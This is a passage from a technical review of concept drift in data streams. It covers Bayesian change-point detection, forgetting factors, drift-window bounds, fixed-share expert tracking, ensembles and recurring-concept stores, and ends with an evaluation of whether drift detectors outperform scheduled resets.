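The full recursion gives about 50% after the first failure, because it also allows for the possibility that the change came a few cases earlier and the old rule then succeeded once or twice by luck. After the second failure, it also gives more than 99%. After ten failures in a row, this learner gives the next case about a 9% chance of success, compared with 98.9% for the learner that assumed a fixed world. Both started with the same prior on the success rate and saw the same results.

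A long record speeds detection only if failures in it are rare. With the same hazard rate, one failure after 100 straight successes gives about a 9% probability of a change, and one after 10,000 gives about 91%. But if a rule has succeeded 80% of the time, it takes about six straight failures to make a change more likely than not. A longer record barely changes that number, because it only makes the learner more certain that one failure in five is normal.

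The news classifier is closer to the 80% rule. After 1,000 articles with 5% errors, three errors in a row make a change more likely than not. But after the change in the running example, the classifier is still right about four out of five articles, so the evidence builds up slowly. On average, it takes roughly 60 articles for a change to become more likely than not, and this average is nearly the same after 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 articles. It can't be compared directly with the delays in the table, because three errors in a row also occur by chance about once in 8,400 articles when the error rate stays at 5%.

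The estimated probability of a change also depends on the prior for how often the old rule fails after one. A uniform prior implies that it fails half the time on average. If changes usually leave the rule right 80% of the time, the two-way comparison gives a probability of change of only 17% after the first failure.

Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from the drilling of a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index and dates of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the most probable run length dropped to zero at about the points where the average jumped. The demonstrations show that the method works on varied data, but they can't establish how well it compares with other detectors because Adams and MacKay did not report delays or false alarm rates.

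### The hazard rate

The hazard rate comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. As Glock, Sobieczky and colleagues (2023) explain, "survival" here means that the series continues without a change. For a run that has already reached length τ − 1, the hazard at the next step is

H(τ) = P(gap = τ) / P(gap ≥ τ),

where the gap is the number of cases between two changes. If the gaps follow a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard rate is 1/λ at every age.

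Adams and MacKay fixed λ in advance, at 250 for the well and the share index and at 1,000 weeks for the mining disasters. For daily share returns, 250 amounts to about one change per trading year. Someone running a classifier could estimate λ from past changes in the same stream or from how long similar classifiers lasted. Both methods rely on rare events, so the estimate is usually rough.

Setting H too low does limited damage. In the running example, a value ten times too low delays detection by about 17 cases, or between two and three extra errors. The delay is short because evidence multiplies from case to case, so the number of cases needed depends only on the logarithm of H. Setting H too high can do more harm. With H at 1/100, two errors in a row make a change more likely than not, and at a steady 5% error rate this happens by chance about once in 420 articles.

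A wrong hazard rate also affects learners that raise no alarms. Many simple learners correct their estimate after each case by a fixed fraction of the error, called the learning rate. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* found that, for such a learner, each hazard rate has a single best learning rate. This best rate generally rises with the hazard rate, but falls almost to zero when changes come at nearly every step, because recent results are then useless for predicting the next one and the best guess is the average over many concepts.

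A learner can also infer the hazard rate as it goes. In *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) extended the earlier models by treating the rate as another unknown with its own probability distribution. They report that this also helps to identify when changes occur.

If the hazard rate is constant but unknown, long survival should lower the estimate. With a uniform prior on H, a learner that has seen n cases and no change estimates the rate at 1/(n + 2), by the same formula as for the success rate. For a rule that has never failed, this cancels the earlier advantage of a long record, because a failure under the old rule and a change are both n times less probable. In the two-way comparison, one failure then puts the probability of a change at about one third, whether the rule had succeeded ten times or 10,000 times. A second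 failure restores the advantage, raising the probability to about 70% after ten successes and more than 99% after 1,000.

For the news classifier, lowering the hazard rate in this way adds about 17 cases to the detection delay each time the record becomes ten times longer. Between 1,000 and 100,000 articles, this learner's delay grows by about 34 cases, while DDM's grows by more than 800. A rule's long survival therefore justifies some extra caution about declaring a change, but far less than DDM applies.

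A rule's long survival is a weaker reason to lower the estimated rate of change if other evidence already establishes that rate. If hundreds of similar news classifiers each lasted about 10,000 articles, one that has lasted 20,000 may simply have been lucky. Some hazards also rise with age. Glock and colleagues studied bearings that go through a running-in phase, a long phase of steady wear and a final phase in which wear accelerates and the machine fails. Long steady wear in such a machine is a reason to expect the final phase sooner.

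Glock and colleagues also don't count predictable shifts, which they call trends, as changes. Their method forecasts the series and then applies CUSUM to the difference between the forecast and the data. A predictable shift raises no alarm if the forecasting model has learned it, so the hazard rate needs to cover only the unpredictable changes.

### Forgetting factors

A cheaper way to prevent old successes from outweighing new failures is to reduce their weight at every step. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *The Silent Scholar Problem*, do this in a model of how software agents could keep track of whether a proposition is true. The agent keeps a count α of supporting evidence and a count β of contrary evidence. At each step it multiplies both by a forgetting factor γ and adds the new result y, which is 1 for support and 0 for contradiction:

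αₜ = γαₜ₋₁ + yₜ

βₜ = γβₜ₋₁ + (1 − yₜ)

The total weight of evidence, α + β, then levels off at 1/(1 − γ), where each step adds as much as it removes. This limits how much even a long record can count. A factor γ of 0.999 gives an effective memory of 1,000 cases, and 0.99 gives 100.

This removes the worst effect of a long history, but the learner still reacts slowly within its limit. With a factor of 0.999, a long run of successes followed by ten failures leaves the expected success rate at 99.0%, almost the same as for the fixed-world learner. It takes 693 straight failures to bring the expected rate down to 50%. In the running example, the estimated error rate also takes 693 cases to get halfway from 5% to 20%.

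With a factor of 0.99, the estimate moves halfway to the new rate in 69 cases, but it is noisier. When the true rate is steady at 5%, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a factor of 0.999. More data does not reduce this noise, because the learner discards old evidence as fast as it collects new.

Chong and colleagues argue that forgetting keeps the agent's uncertainty from ever falling to zero, which gives it a lasting reason to seek feedback. Their proof assumes that both supporting and contrary evidence keep arriving. Without contrary evidence, forgetting drives the uncertainty toward zero. Suppose the counts of supporting and contrary evidence both start at 1, the forgetting factor is 0.999 and 10,000 successes follow. The contrary count, which came only from the prior, shrinks to 0.000045, and the agent expects a failure about once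 in 22 million cases. An agent that never forgets would expect one in about 10,000. Applying the factor only to the evidence, and leaving the prior counts at 1, avoids this problem, and the agent then expects a failure about once in 1,000 cases.

A fixed forgetting factor discards evidence at the same speed whether the rule is succeeding or failing. The run-length method keeps a long record while new results agree with it, but gives most weight to the latest few cases when they don't.

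### Learning from surprise

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, try to get this flexibility without specifying how often the world changes. They make learning depend on surprise, which they distinguish from improbability. In one of their examples, colleagues await the choice of a new chief executive from four candidates. One colleague strongly favours the first candidate and another has no opinion, but both give the second candidate a 25% chance. If the second candidate wins, the colleague who favoured the first is more surprised.

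To measure this, let πₙ(θ) be the learner's belief about the unknown quantity θ after n cases. Let p̂_X(θ) be the belief that an observer with no earlier opinion would form from the new case X alone. The surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

S(X) = ∫ πₙ(θ) · ln( πₙ(θ) / p̂_X(θ) ) dθ.

Commitment is the negative entropy of the belief πₙ, so it is high when the belief is concentrated on a narrow range. If θ is a rule's success rate and the prior is uniform, the surprise of a first failure is about 3.8 after ten successes and 12.7 after 1,000. As in the run-length calculation, a longer record of success makes a failure more surprising.

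Raw surprise rises with the learner's commitment to a belief, even when the results agree with it. After 1,000 successes, another success has a surprise of 5.2, which is higher than the surprise of a failure after only ten successes. The learner therefore has to compare each value with what is normal at its current level of commitment.

Faraji and colleagues propose a learning rule that changes the belief so that the same event would be less surprising if it happened again. They applied it to a one-dimensional prediction task and to the exploration of a maze with more than 200 parameters. They report that it shifts the balance between old and new information without information about how often the environment changes. But a user must still choose how far a given amount of surprise should shift that balance. A learner that reacts strongly to surprise behaves as if changes were frequent, so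 this choice partly replaces the hazard rate.

### Whether permanent doubt wastes evidence

A learner that always allows for change predicts less accurately while nothing changes. After 1,000 successes, the run-length learner with a hazard rate of 1/1000 expects a failure with a probability of about 0.2%, twice the fixed-world learner's 0.1%. If the rule is permanent, the higher figure is wrong, and further successes never remove the error entirely unless the learner also lowers its hazard rate.

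The loss is small, though, and the learner still has its evidence. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions about the future, which amounts to a loss of predictive information. The paper distinguishes this from a justified change of belief and proves that exact Bayesian updating can adapt without forgetting. The run-length learner updates in this way if it keeps every run length. After one failure, the probability that the old record still applies is about 50%, and later successes raise it again. The probability of a change falls from 50% to about 33% after one success, to 9% after nine, and to about 1% after 99.

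Exact updating takes more computation as the stream gets longer, because the list of run lengths grows with it. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose total probability is below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000, but this loses evidence. After 1,000 successes, three straight failures push the probability of the old run below the threshold, and the learner deletes it. If a brief fault caused the failures, the learner has to rebuild its confidence from nothing, unless the system has stored the old rule separately.

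Neural networks and other large models only approximate exact updating, and Sanati and colleagues found forgetting in all the deep-learning settings they tested. They also found that training efficiency is not monotonically related to forgetting, so minimizing forgetting does not always make a model learn faster.

The worry about outliers is more justified. If a rule's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, replacing it after a single failure would replace it needlessly about once in 1,000 cases. Waiting for two failures in a row reduces this to about once in a million. If the change makes the rule fail every time, waiting adds only one more error. If the new failure rate is only 20%, two failures in a row take 30 cases on average to appear, and counting failures over a longer stretch works better. Neither remedy helps with outliers that come in bursts, such as a logging fault that records ten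 correct answers as errors, because the run-length method assumes that results within a run are independent.

*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying the decision in a similar way for measured quantities such as temperatures or prices. A large error may mean that the quantity has changed, in which case the learner should trust its old belief less. It may also mean that the measurement was faulty, in which case the learner should trust the measurement less. One error seldom shows which, so in their method the learner prepares to reduce both its confidence in the old belief and the precision it assumes for the measurements, then waits for the next observation.

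Let P be the variance of the old belief, R the variance of a measurement and β the degree of loosening, from 0 to 1. The new measurement then gets a weight of

P / (P + (1 − β)R).

If the old belief is as precise as an average of 100 measurements, P is R/100, and the new measurement has a weight of about 1% when β is 0, 9% when β is 0.9 and 50% when β is 0.99. After a surprising measurement, the method picks the β that would have made it least surprising, but carries that value forward only as a candidate. If the next measurement is also surprising, the method keeps the loosening and the estimate moves quickly. If the next measurement fits the old belief, the method drops the loosening, and the outlier has had little effect.

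Shinohara and colleagues simulated a task that mixed outliers with lasting changes. They compared their method with an adaptive Kalman filter (a standard way to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements) and with two versions of their own method, one that used a fixed β and one that loosened only the old belief. None of the settings they tried for these alternatives did better than their method at both tracking changes and staying stable after outliers. A Bayesian model given information about the simulated environment tracked changes better than their method but was less stable after outliers. The evidence comes from one kind of simulated task, and they limit their claim to it.

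## Discarding, down-weighting and reviving old rules

When a learner detects signs that a concept has changed, it can delete its old evidence and old rule, reduce their weight, or store them in case the old concept returns. Deletion is the simplest option, but the learner cannot undo it.

### How much history to keep

A learner that expects steady drift can train on only the latest n cases. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one includes cases from concepts that no longer hold. Suppose that the learner wants to estimate an error rate, and that the concept moves by at most Δ per case in total variation distance. The standard error of the estimate is at most 0.5/√n, and the oldest case in the window is out of date by at most about nΔ. The total error is then roughly at most

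0.5/√n + nΔ,

which is lowest at n = (1/(4Δ))^(2/3).

| Drift per case, Δ | Best window | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 184 | 0.055 |
| 0.00015 (the reader's reversal, spread over 1,000 articles) | 141 | 0.063 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 0.119 |

When drift is ten times faster, the best window is less than a quarter as long, but the error bound only about doubles. The exact length matters little, since at Δ = 0.0001 a window half or twice the best length raises the bound by 11% to 14%. The bound is also higher than it needs to be, because the average case in the window is only half as old as the oldest. Accounting for this lengthens the best window to 292 cases and lowers the bound to 0.044.

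Choosing a rule takes more data than estimating one error rate, because the learner has to rank every candidate rule using the same sample. Theorists measure the richness of a family of rules by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into two categories in every possible way. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the sampling error as proportional to √(d/n) and the drift error as proportional to nΔ. The best achievable error is then proportional to (dΔ)^(1/3), a result they credit to Long. Using Bartlett's model of drift, Barve and Long proved in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that no learner can keep its excess error below ε if the drift per case exceeds a constant times ε³/d, so halving ε cuts this limit to an eighth.

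This cube-root law assumes the worst kind of label noise. *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) gives the limit mentioned earlier, ε²/d for drift in the right answers alone, which corresponds to an error proportional to √(dΔ). Clean labels help because a rule that makes no mistakes on n clean cases probably has an error of order d/n, much smaller than √(d/n). With d = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, balancing d/n against nΔ gives a window of 100 cases and an error bound of 0.02.

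The news reader's occasional whims fall between these two extremes. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied this kind of noise, where each label's chance of being wrong stays below some limit under one half. They proved that the square-root law still holds, but the method that achieves it can take exponential time. Their fast algorithm for linear classifiers has an excess error that grows as Δ^(1/3). They also give evidence, based on an unproven conjecture, that no fast algorithm can improve on that rate. A cube-root error can therefore result from limited computing time, even when the data would support a better rule.

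### When the speed of drift is unknown

All these windows depend on Δ, which users seldom know. Estimating it directly is often impossible, because each concept may last for only one case. Mazzetto and Upfal's method avoids the problem by testing whether a longer window would help:

1. Start with a window of the latest case, so r = 1.
2. Compare the latest r cases with the latest 2r, and find the rule whose measured error differs most between the two.
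3. If sampling noise could explain the difference, double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop and learn from the latest r cases.

Mazzetto and Upfal proved that, with high probability, the method's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If nothing has changed, the method keeps at least half of the record and loses almost no accuracy.

The constant factor is large, however. With the proof's constants and a 5% chance of failure, the rise in the news classifier's error rate from 5% to 20% cannot stop the doubling until more than 50,000 articles after the change, whereas ADWIN needs about 500. The proof shows that a learner can adapt without knowing the speed of drift, but a practical system would need lower thresholds and would lose the formal guarantee. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) addresses part of this problem for a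 simpler task by estimating the sampling error from the data, which can tighten the bound.

### Fixed share

A window discards old cases but still produces a single rule. Another approach keeps several rules, called experts, and changes how much weight each one gets. Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm follows from one assumption, that after each case the best expert changes with probability α, to one of the others chosen at random. The switching rate α is the hazard rate for a change of best expert.

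Let w[i] be the current weight of expert i and ℓ[i] its loss on the latest case. The first step rewards experts for accuracy:

v[i] = w[i] · exp(−ηℓ[i]) / Σⱼ w[j] · exp(−ηℓ[j]).

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the correct answer, and the learning rate η is 1, this is Bayes' rule. The second step allows for a switch before the next case:

w_new[i] = (1 − α) · v[i] + α · (1 − v[i]) / (K − 1).

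The first term covers the possibility that expert i was already the best, and the second covers a switch to it from another expert.

Without the second step, an expert that has lost most of its weight takes a long time to regain it. Suppose one expert predicts from the news reader's old tastes and another from the reversed ones. They disagree only on articles about houses and holiday homes, which make up a sixth of the stream, and on those each gives its own answer a probability of 95%. After 1,000 articles under the old tastes, the second expert's weight is about 10⁻¹⁹². When the reader's tastes reverse, it takes about another 1,000 articles for its weight to catch up with the first expert's.

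With fixed share and α = 0.001, the second expert's weight never falls below about 0.001. Each article that supports it multiplies its odds by 19, so two or three such articles, which arrive within about 12 to 18 articles, usually give it most of the weight. This is faster than the 42-case limit for detectors that only count errors, because the algorithm compares two rules on the articles where they differ. But fixed share cannot create new rules, so it recovers this quickly only if some expert already gives the right answers.

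### The price of switching

The usual measure of such an algorithm is its tracking regret. This is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss of the best sequence of experts in hindsight, where that sequence may contain only a limited number of switches. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, derive a bound for logarithmic loss by treating fixed share as a mixture over all possible sequences of experts. The mixture gives the data at least as much probability as any one sequence contributes to it. In a version that also allows a "switch" to the same expert, a sequence of m stretches over t cases has a prior probability of at least

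K⁻ᵐ · αᵐ⁻¹ · (1 − α)ᵗ⁻ᵐ.

Taking logarithms limits the extra loss to

m·ln K + (m − 1)·ln(1/α) + (t − m)·ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first term is the extra loss from identifying the right expert in each stretch, the second is the extra loss from each switch, and the third is the extra loss from allowing for a switch when none occurs. With ten experts, 100,000 cases, ten stretches and a switching rate α of 1/10,000, the bound is about 116. Setting α ten times too low raises the bound to 128, and setting it ten times too high raises it to 185.

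Koolen and de Rooij point out that a badly chosen rate adds a penalty proportional to the length of the stream. Even with the best fixed rate, the bound keeps growing after the last switch. They discuss versions that lower the rate over time or learn it from the data.

For any losses between 0 and 1, including losses chosen by an opponent, Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, give the tracking regret of fixed share over T rounds as at most proportional to

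√(S·T·ln(KT/S)),

where S is the number of stretches, so that the comparison sequence switches at most S − 1 times. The factor √T comes from having to learn from noisy or hostile losses, S counts how often that learning has to start again, and the logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose the experts and the switching times. If S stays fixed while T grows, the average regret per round falls towards zero. If changes keep coming at the same rate, S grows with T and the guaranteed average stops improving.

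The number of switches is a poor measure of change when the best expert changes often but the experts' average losses change only slightly. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) therefore also considers the total drift V, the sum of the changes in those average losses. In general, the best possible regret over T rounds then grows as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). If the drift is Δ in every round, V equals TΔ and the regret per round is proportional to Δ^(1/3), so the cube-root law applies here too.

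Fixed share returns the same small amount of weight to every expert. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) lets both the amount and the experts that receive it depend on past losses. If a share q of the returned weight goes to the expert that becomes best after a switch, the switch adds ln(1/q) to the regret bound. With 100 experts and an even split, the added term is 4.6. If the history suggests that the reader alternates between two tastes, splitting the weight evenly between those two experts reduces the term to 0.7. Hu used a small transformer network to choose the settings after each round. This version had the lowest average regret in all seven kinds of simulated change and on one household-electricity dataset. Hu presents the electricity result as a check on the method, not as broad evidence.

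### Ensembles that replace their members

Drift ensembles combine weighting with learning, so they can acquire a rule that no member had at the start. Dynamic Weighted Majority trains every member on each new case and cuts the weight of any member that errs. It deletes members whose weight falls too far below the best member's, and adds a new member when the ensemble as a whole errs. If each mistake halves a member's weight and the cutoff is 1% of the best member's weight, a member that errs on 20% of articles will be deleted about 47 articles after one that errs on 5% joins.

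Noise also makes this ensemble add members. With 5% noise and no change, it would add one about every twenty articles. The algorithm therefore has a setting that allows additions and deletions only at every p-th case, which reduces unnecessary additions but slows the response to a real change.

Learn++.NSE trains a new classifier on each batch of data and keeps all the old ones. It weights each classifier mainly by its recent errors, counting errors more heavily on cases that the whole ensemble got wrong. In the first batch after the reader's reversal, the old classifiers misclassify 20% of articles, but this weighting raises their weighted error to about 56%. A classifier with a weighted error above one half gets no credit for that batch. Its vote shrinks as bad batches accumulate and grows again if the old concept returns. The drawback is that the collection grows with every batch.

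Adaptive Random Forest gives each of its decision trees a separate drift detector. When a detector gives a warning, the algorithm starts training a replacement tree in the background, and when the detector raises an alarm, the algorithm replaces the old tree with the new one. The trees are trained on different samples of the data and different features, so their detectors may raise alarms at different times. A false alarm usually removes one tree instead of the whole forest, although running many detectors produces more false alarms in total.

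### Stores of recurring concepts

If a concept returns, testing an old rule takes far fewer labels than learning a new one, which is why the later FLORA programs stored old descriptions. *Use of Ensembles of Fourier Spectra in Capturing Recurrent Concepts in Data Streams* (Sakthithasan, Pears and colleagues, 2018) reviews several successors, which differ mainly in how they choose which stored rule to revive. Gama and Kosina pair each classifier with a "referee", a second model that learns where the first one tends to be right. When a new concept appears, the system revives the classifier with the highest score from its referee, or trains a new one if no score is high enough. Gomes and colleagues' system relies on explicit information about the context, which many streams lack.

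Sakthithasan and colleagues address the memory that such stores need. Their system grows a forest of decision trees and monitors each one with a drift detector. When the detector on the best current classifier signals a change, the system proceeds as follows:

1. If that classifier is a tree, it compares the tree's accuracy with that of the best stored rule.
2. If the tree is better by more than a set margin, it compresses the tree with a Fourier transform, which can represent a tree approximately with a small number of coefficients.
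3. It merges the result with a similar stored rule, or stores it separately if none is similar enough.
4. It chooses the most accurate classifier from the forest and the store to make the next predictions.

Merging similar rules reportedly improved accuracy and reduced memory use and running time compared with storing each rule separately. It may also help when a concept returns in a slightly different form or as a combination of earlier concepts.

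The more old rules are stored, the more likely it is that one of them will fit the latest few cases by luck. In the fixed-share example, choosing among 100 equally plausible rules instead of two takes about one or two more articles on the contested subject, if the other rules are equally easy to tell apart. The risk of a lucky match is greater when the stored rules differ only on rare inputs.

### Bayes with Adaptive Memory

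Bayes with Adaptive Memory (BAM) stores past observations instead of finished rules. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) designed it to solve two opposite problems. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives too much weight to a long record, while methods that reset after a change have to relearn a concept from scratch when it returns.

BAM decides, for each new batch of data Dₜ, which earlier batches to use. If θ is the unknown quantity, its updated belief is proportional to

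p(θ) · p(Dₜ | θ) · Πⱼ p(Dⱼ | θ)^wⱼ,

where p(θ) is the original prior and each weight wⱼ is 1 if the learner reuses batch j and 0 if it ignores it. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and weights that shrink with age give a forgetting factor. BAM instead chooses the combination that makes the new batch most probable, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original prior. With t − 1 earlier batches there are 2ᵗ⁻¹ combinations, so the program uses a greedy search.

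Suppose the memory holds six batches of 15 attempts with the same rule. The rule succeeded 12 times in each of three batches and three times in each of the others. In a new batch of 15, it succeeds 12 times. Starting from a uniform prior, a learner gives this result a probability of about 2% if it uses all six old batches, 6% if it uses none, and 22% if it uses only the three with 12 successes. BAM would therefore choose those three.

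This selection can also exaggerate the effect of luck. If the new batch happens to contain unusually many successes, BAM will tend to pick the luckiest old batches and become too confident in a high success rate. The penalty limits this. In Nassar and colleagues' first experiment, the success rate moved up and down between 0.2 and 0.8 every 100 steps, and each step supplied 15 results. Ordinary updating became very confident in the average rate. Adams and MacKay's run-length method followed the changes with a slight delay. BAM followed them without that delay, but its estimates were less smooth. Adding the penalty made them smoother and made BAM less confident.

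The second experiment used a simulated cart that had to swing a pole upright while gravity changed. In one version, the program was told when gravity had changed but not its new value. BAM started from scratch the first time it met each value. When a value returned, BAM recovered good performance soon after one trial, while a learner that reset at every change needed several. In another version, the program wasn't told about changes. The run-length method's performance dropped sharply after changes because it had to relearn, even when gravity returned to a familiar value. Using the run-length method only to decide when BAM should choose its memories again worked about as well as choosing them after every trial, and took about five searches instead of 60.

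The third task was to choose repeatedly among options whose values switched between two levels. BAM, combined with a standard rule for exploring options, had the lowest regret with both 10 and 50 options. The run-length method did well with 10 but reset too often with 50.

In the last experiment, a linear model classified handwritten digits rotated by various angles. BAM used ten labelled examples from each test set to choose among 32 sets of training images, and reached 71.8% accuracy. A single model trained on all the images reached 55%. That model did not use the ten examples, so the result shows that selecting relevant data can beat pooling everything, but not that BAM beats other ways of adapting.

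All four experiments used models with exact formulas for the updated belief. Nassar and colleagues left neural networks to future work. They also left open how to limit the memory, which otherwise keeps growing.

### The cost of deleting a valid rule

A learner that resets itself after a false alarm discards a valid rule and has to learn it again. If a new rule's excess error after n cases is 0.5/√n, relearning adds about 31 errors over the first 1,000 articles, close to the 30 assumed earlier for one retraining. One false alarm can also lead to another. DDM restarts its statistics after each alarm, and if the replacement rule soon reaches a 5% error rate, the chance of a false alarm shortly after the restart is again as high as one in five.

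Even a correct alarm doesn't always justify a full reset. After the reader's reversal, a learner that keeps 1,000 old articles would need about 1,000 new ones before new examples outnumber old ones on the contested subject. It would make about 150 extra errors in that time, compared with 31 after a full reset, so the reset is better. But if the reader reverses preference on only 1% of the stream, keeping the old data causes about nine extra errors, while a reset still causes 31. Under these assumptions, a reset reduces errors only if the reversal affects more than about 3.4% of the stream. This may be one reason why keeping all the data often works well in practice.

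False alarms can also damage a store of recurring concepts. If an alarm comes 200 articles after a learner starts on a concept, the formula above gives the unfinished rule an excess error of about 3.5 percentage points. Sakthithasan and colleagues' system stores fixed copies, so its copy of this rule would never improve. The margin in their accuracy test keeps weak copies out once the store has a good one, but it gives less protection when the store is empty. Late alarms contaminate the stored rule with data from the new concept. If a concept is stable for 1,000 articles and then changes, and ADWIN raises its alarm 500 articles later, a third of the tree's training data comes from the new concept.

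A safer policy is to keep the old rule running beside its replacement and compare them on the same new labels. If the alarm was false, the old rule soon proves better and the learner can restore it. Running both takes more memory and computing time, but a classifier needs no extra labels, because each correct answer can be used to score every rule.

The comparison is harder when a system learns only the result of the action it takes, because it has to try an abandoned action to find out whether that action has become useful again. Wei and colleagues proved that even with no noise and a single change, such a system cannot in general avoid a regret of about √T. Regret can stay constant if the system sees the results of every option.

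## Whether drift detectors improve predictions

A learner can reset, reweight or retrain its rules on a schedule instead of waiting for a drift detector's alarm. A detector is therefore worth running only if its alarms improve predictions or save resources compared with a schedule, or if somebody needs to know that a change has happened. Critics have argued since 2017 that the alarms add little to accuracy on the usual test streams.

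### Periodic resets and autocorrelated labels

Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, made an early version of this criticism in *Classifier Concept Drift Detection and the Illusion of Progress* (2017). He described a baseline that discards the model and starts again after every N cases, regardless of the data. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) cites his experiments as evidence that frequent retraining improves accuracy even without a detector. A periodic reset can therefore rival a detector on standard streams.

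The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning here that neighbouring cases tend to have the same label. In one widely used stream, the task is to predict whether the price of electricity in New South Wales will rise or fall. In tests by Gower-Winter and colleagues, always giving the more common answer scored 57.4%, but repeating the previous answer scored 84.8%. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence, scored 76.3% when it learned from the whole stream, about 82% when DDM or ADWIN triggered its resets, and 86.3% when it was reset every 60 cases. On another standard stream, Forest Covertype, repeating the previous label scored 91.4% and beat all 21 other methods.

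Resetting a model can improve its predictions even when nothing has changed. Suppose that relevant and irrelevant articles are equally common, that each article has a 95% chance of sharing the previous article's label, and that the recorded inputs carry no information about the labels. The distribution P(X, Y) is the same at every moment, so there is no drift. A model trained on the whole stream is right 50% of the time. A model that resets every 100 articles, and repeats the first label it sees until the next reset, is right about 55% of the time. Resetting every ten articles raises this to about 78%.

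A detector that raised an alarm every ten articles would get the same benefit, although every alarm would be false. It would be better to give the model the previous label as an input, which would make it right 95% of the time without any resets. This only works if labels arrive immediately, as they do in most stream experiments but rarely in practice.

### The window dilemma

Gower-Winter and colleagues make the more general objection that the change a detector measures depends on where it divides the stream into older and newer parts. Suppose the news classifier's error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after article 900, and a detector compares the two halves of the first 1,000 articles. The second half contains 400 articles from the old concept and 100 from the new one, so its expected error rate is 8%. The detector measures a rise of three percentage points instead of 15.

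Gower-Winter and colleagues give an example in which the average of a measured quantity climbs in steps from 0 to 10 over the window. The averages of the two halves differ by only about 5. Moving the split later brings the second average closer to the present value but takes the first further from the starting value, so with a steady climb the two still differ by about 5. They call this the window dilemma. Choosing the right split requires knowing how the concept changed, which the detector is supposed to find out. ADWIN reduces the problem for a single abrupt change by trying many splits, but no split recovers the full size of a steady climb.

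Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, mainly because nobody can check the alarms. On real streams, researchers seldom know when the concept changed, so they attach a detector to a model and see whether the model's accuracy improves. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that an improvement doesn't imply that the alarm was correct, even though a correct alarm may improve accuracy. They also cite a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to give better accuracy, up to a point. The extra alarms may have helped simply by causing models to be retrained more often on recent data.

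The fallacy is real, but "ill-posed" seems too strong for detectors that monitor errors. Whether the news classifier's error rate has risen above 5% is a definite question that we can answer with later labels. The false-alarm guarantees for CUSUM and e-detectors don't require a list of past drifts either. The objection is stronger against the claim that an alarm marks a change in the whole concept, and against using accuracy after retraining to score detectors.

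### A test on 11 real streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested how much detectors help by comparing 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams, with 1,600 to 581,012 cases each. They used test-then-train evaluation and left nearly all settings at their defaults. The single models were naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. Besides DDM and ADWIN, they tested D3 and IBDD, two detectors that use only the inputs. D3 trains a second model to tell old inputs from recent ones, and IBDD was among the best detectors in the Lukats benchmark. The table gives each method's median rank, where 1 is best.

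| What triggers a reset | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 13 |
| Fixed schedule | 12 | 13 |
| DDM | 14 | 9 |
| ADWIN | 16 | 12 |
| D3 with logistic regression | 15 | 10 |
| D3 with a Hoeffding tree | 9 | 9 |
| IBDD | 10 | 11 |

These figures favor detectors more than the paper's argument suggests. Every detector ranked better than doing nothing. The fixed schedule beat three of the five detectors for naive Bayes but none for the Hoeffding tree, probably because a tree that restarts every 60 cases has little time to grow. On a stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes, scheduled resets lowered the tree's accuracy from 54.9% to 40.0%, while ADWIN raised it to 61.3%. The schedules also had some advantage on three streams, because Gower-Winter and colleagues chose those intervals to match a month or a season.

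The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector. Adaptive Random Forest, whose trees each have their own detector, had a median rank of 2. Aggregated Mondrian Forest, an online forest without detectors, ranked 3. An ordinary random forest retrained from scratch at regular intervals ranked 3 when it learned from all past data, and 4 when it learned only from the cases since its last retraining, which on most streams meant the latest 50. A random forest that stopped learning after the first 100 cases ranked 14.

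The online forests had an advantage because they learned from each label as soon as it arrived, while the ordinary forests learned from it only at the next retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore ran the online forests again on the ordinary forests' schedule. The accuracies below are simple averages of the published results for the 11 streams.

| Forest | Drift detectors | Median rank in first test | Average accuracy in first test | Average accuracy on shared schedule | Streams won on shared schedule |
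|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | Yes | 2 | 79.9% | 74.5% | 0 |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest | No | 3 | 80.4% | 75.8% | 0 |
| Random forest, all past data | No | 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 8 |
| Random forest, recent data | No | 4 | 76.8% | 76.8% | 3 |

On the shared schedule, an ordinary random forest had the highest accuracy on every stream. This is strong evidence that much of the online forests' lead came from getting labels sooner. It is weaker evidence against drift detectors, because the Mondrian forest has none and lost nearly as much accuracy as the forests that do. The four forests also differ in how they grow their trees, so a direct test would run the same forest on the same schedule with and without its detectors.

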